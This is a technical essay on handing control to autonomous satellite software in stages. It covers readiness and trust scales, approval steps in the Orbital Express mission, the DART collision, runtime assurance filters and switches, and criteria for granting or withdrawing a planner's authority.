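Hobbs and colleagues propose two parallel scales, one for the autonomy's readiness and one for trust. On the trust scale, the system's performance must be acceptable and understandable to its designer, then to a tester, then to an operator in a simulator, and eventually to the whole community of operators in conditions that include likely errors.

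On their readiness scale, a simulation that doesn't run in real time belongs at about level 4. Real-time tests with highly realistic inputs, which can include replayed mission data, reach level 5. Level 6 requires the software to meet its qualification criteria and run on relevant hardware such as a flatsat. Shadow mode on a satellite provides some of the realism of level 7, but it doesn't show how the satellite would respond to the system's commands.

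The definitions still need work. The level 7 description of the software, "early prototypes", repeats the level 3 description almost word for word, although level 6 already requires code that complies with all flight standards. Hobbs and colleagues present the scales as a starting point for discussion. They also describe a separate scale for machine learning, with a useful rule that any change prompted by monitoring or user feedback sends a level 9 system back to level 7. Under that rule, retraining a planner would lower its rating.

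### Removing the approvals

A readiness level doesn't specify how operators should hand over control. Orbital Express, a 2007 mission by the US defence research agency DARPA, handed it over gradually. The mission demonstrated satellite repairs and refuelling in orbit, using ASTRO, a spacecraft built by Boeing, to service a second satellite, NextSat.

According to Defense Industry Daily's *Orbital Express*, the early demonstrations used the lowest levels of autonomy. ASTRO had to stop several times and wait for an "approval to proceed" from the ground. In one of them, it pumped 19.2 pounds of fluid to NextSat, against a target of 17, and installed a battery with its robot arm. Boeing planned to require fewer approvals in later demonstrations and none at the highest levels of autonomy.

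By May, ASTRO could separate from NextSat, back away to ten metres, hold its position for a full orbit, then return and capture it. New Atlas reported that ground controllers did not intervene or exchange relative navigation data with the satellites during this test.

The approvals let controllers stop a bad step and required the team to examine each result before the next step began. The team could also run the same task at several levels of autonomy to compare them. Boeing lists eight transfers of a battery or computer at varying levels of autonomy, and six rendezvous exercises over distances from 12 metres to more than 400 kilometres. It also lists aborts, some commanded from the ground and some by the spacecraft itself.

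Boeing (2007) called the mission an unqualified success. A member of the mission team told Spaceflight Now that it had met all its success criteria, which he hadn't expected at the start. Although one task was fully autonomous, the ground still had a part in others. For the last long-range rendezvous, ASTRO began its three-day chase with navigation data from the ground.

NASA's DART spacecraft had attempted a rendezvous two years earlier without this kind of control, and it collided with its target satellite. DART followed a preset program and, according to NASA's public summary of the accident, could not receive commands in flight, so nobody could correct it or call off the attempt. The summary traces part of the problem to a GPS receiver with a constant error in its velocity readings. Before launch, NASA's team had used a simulator that modeled these readings as perfect.

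Autonomy can increase in separate steps for different functions and situations, rather than along a single scale from manual to automatic. Jones, Stafford and colleagues use a taxonomy in *Recommendations to Advance Space Trusted Autonomy* with separate levels for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They also rate initial deployment, routine work and unusual events separately. For example, an imaging planner could fully control its analysis from the first day while operators still send every command. Later, it could run routine passes but hand control back whenever a sensor fails.

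### Runtime assurance

When operators stop approving each command, a separate mechanism on the satellite has to catch the dangerous ones. This mechanism, called runtime assurance, passes, changes or replaces autonomous commands to keep the satellite within set limits.

The filtering form changes a command as little as possible. Suppose a sensor must stay at least 45 degrees from the Sun. If θ is its present angle from the Sun, the safety margin is h = θ − 45. A simple filter solves this problem many times a minute:

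choose u as close as possible to u_desired, such that dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here u_desired is the turning rate the network outputs, u is the rate the filter allows, and α determines how early the filter begins to act. The condition limits how fast the margin can shrink, and the limit tightens as the margin gets smaller. With α = 0.1 per second, the sensor may turn towards the Sun at up to 1.5 degrees per second when it is 60 degrees away, but at only 0.2 degrees per second when it is 47 degrees away.

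If the network commands a turning rate of 1 degree per second throughout, the filter passes the command unchanged at 60 degrees and cuts it to 0.2 degrees per second at 47 degrees. At 45 degrees, it allows no further movement towards the Sun. Engineers call h a control barrier function. This simple version assumes that the satellite can change its turning rate instantly, but a real filter must account for the limited force of the wheels.

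The switching form replaces the autonomous controller altogether. It might let the network turn the satellite freely until the sensor is 50 degrees from the Sun, then hand over to a backup that points the solar panels at the Sun and contacts the ground. This keeps the satellite safe but ends the imaging pass. In another version, a simpler controller takes over and tries to finish the pass.

Hobbs and colleagues explain that filters usually interrupt the mission less than switches do. A filter can enforce many limits at once, while a switch generally handles one or a few and tends to intervene earlier than necessary. But a filter needs access to low-level control. A mechanism that works only with waypoints, for instance, can't directly limit wheel torque, so it has to be more conservative.

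In their STARS research programme, Hobbs and colleagues combined a filter with a switch to enforce 14 limits on a simulated satellite's motion, power, temperature and distance from other objects. They used the switch for limits that don't fit the filter's mathematics, such as total fuel use. The operator could adjust the limits and, if the result was still unacceptable, override the network with scripted commands.

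Neither form can correct a false measurement. If the satellite's estimate of its attitude is off by three degrees, a filter that holds the sensor at an estimated 45 degrees may leave it at 42. Engineers can allow for this by setting the limit at 48, but they first need to know the size of the error.

Runtime assurance can also hide a poor planner. The STARS researchers found that networks trained behind a safety mechanism came to depend on it unless the training penalised them for each intervention. A satellite may therefore stay within its limits only because the mechanism keeps overriding its planner. Engineers should count each intervention against the planner. They also need to test the mechanism itself, first by recording what it would have done, as AFRL did in orbit, and then by giving it faults and bad commands on a bench.

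### When to move up and when to move back

Operators can define each step by the conditions for starting it, moving on to the next one, and ending it. The following scheme for the imaging planner illustrates this with invented thresholds.

| Step | Entry | Exit to the next step | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode: operators decide everything | The isolation test passes, and engineers freeze the software version | Reviewers find no serious error in 300 proposals | The planner disturbs other software, or any of its commands reaches the flight controls |
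| Operators approve each command | The software has passed its qualification tests, and operators have practised stopping it | 50 passes end with the battery inside the predicted range | A result falls outside that range without an explanation |
| Operators approve each whole pass | The satellite checks the battery and pointing before it starts | 100 passes run without an intervention by runtime assurance | Runtime assurance intervenes, or the satellite starts a pass on an expired approval |
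| The planner decides alone, once a day, above 75% charge | Runtime assurance has passed fault tests, and one command can switch the planner off | 300 passes run without a broken limit or an intervention | A limit breaks, a sensor disagrees with its backup, or the ground loses contact for a day |
| The planner decides alone in all approved conditions | An independent reviewer accepts the evidence from the earlier steps | None, but operators review the permission every three months | The software changes, the battery degrades or the satellite leaves the tested conditions |

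Withdrawal should normally move the planner back at least one step. Operators should set these rules before they start, because after 299 good passes they would be tempted to explain away a bad one. Each exit decision also needs the full chain of records from proposal to measured effect.

The satellite may be out of contact when something goes wrong, so withdrawing the planner's authority can't depend only on a command from the ground. Operators could make that authority expire after 24 hours unless they renew it. If a fault then cuts off communication, the planner loses its authority within a day and the satellite returns to a simple stored schedule.

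AEGIS, which picks scientific targets for NASA's Mars rovers, was introduced in a similar way. According to Hobbs and colleagues, its operators let it do more and more of the steps in planning an observation before they let it carry one out. They first uploaded it to the rover Opportunity in December 2009, almost six years into its time on Mars, when the main mission was over and the team could accept more risk. Curiosity has used it routinely since 2016, and it was part of Perseverance's main mission from the start.

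### Fly early or test longer?

Casasco argues that machine learning needs experiments in orbit more than other technologies do, to speed up its adoption. The flights described earlier give some support to this view. Engineers learned what their ground tests had left out when InnoCube's wheels were slow to start and when Remote Agent deadlocked.

NASA also argued before DART's launch that such flights demonstrate technologies that engineers can't validate on the ground. The mission cost about $110 million, including the launch, and ended in a collision. The false assumption about DART's GPS receiver was in the simulator, where engineers could have corrected it for far less. Engineers could also have found Starliner's clock error without a flight. In 2026, Hobbs and colleagues' processor tests found two faults before they could use up any of the team's limited time in orbit.

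Early flights are also a poor way to measure reliability. After twenty successful passes, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 14%. Lowering it to 1% would take the 300 passes in the table, or ten months at one pass a day. A short flight is much more useful for checking the simulator, because even one turn can show that a wheel responds late.

The amount of ground evidence required before flight should depend mainly on how much damage a mistake could do and whether operators could recover from it. A failed imaging pass wastes a few watt-hours, and a satellite that points the wrong way for ten minutes can usually turn back. This is one reason early experiments with neural networks have concentrated on attitude control. A wrong thruster burn close to another spacecraft could destroy both, so a system that commands such burns justifies much more testing on the ground.

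Engineers can sometimes get flight data without taking the full risk. In one method that Hobbs and colleagues described in 2022, they test a close approach with two real satellites 50 kilometres apart, using software that makes the satellites behave as if they were one kilometre apart. The thrusters, delays and orbits are real, but an error of 100 metres can't cause a collision. The test can't show how a camera would perform with the other satellite filling its view, so engineers still need to test that in a laboratory or on a later flight.

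A planner that only schedules images can reasonably fly early if it has passed its processor tests, the satellite's main mission is over, and there is a working off switch. Another million simulated orbits would add little if the main doubt is whether the simulated battery behaves like the real one. But if engineers haven't yet run the whole sequence from startup to recharge on the real flight computer, they should do that first, which might take a day or two.
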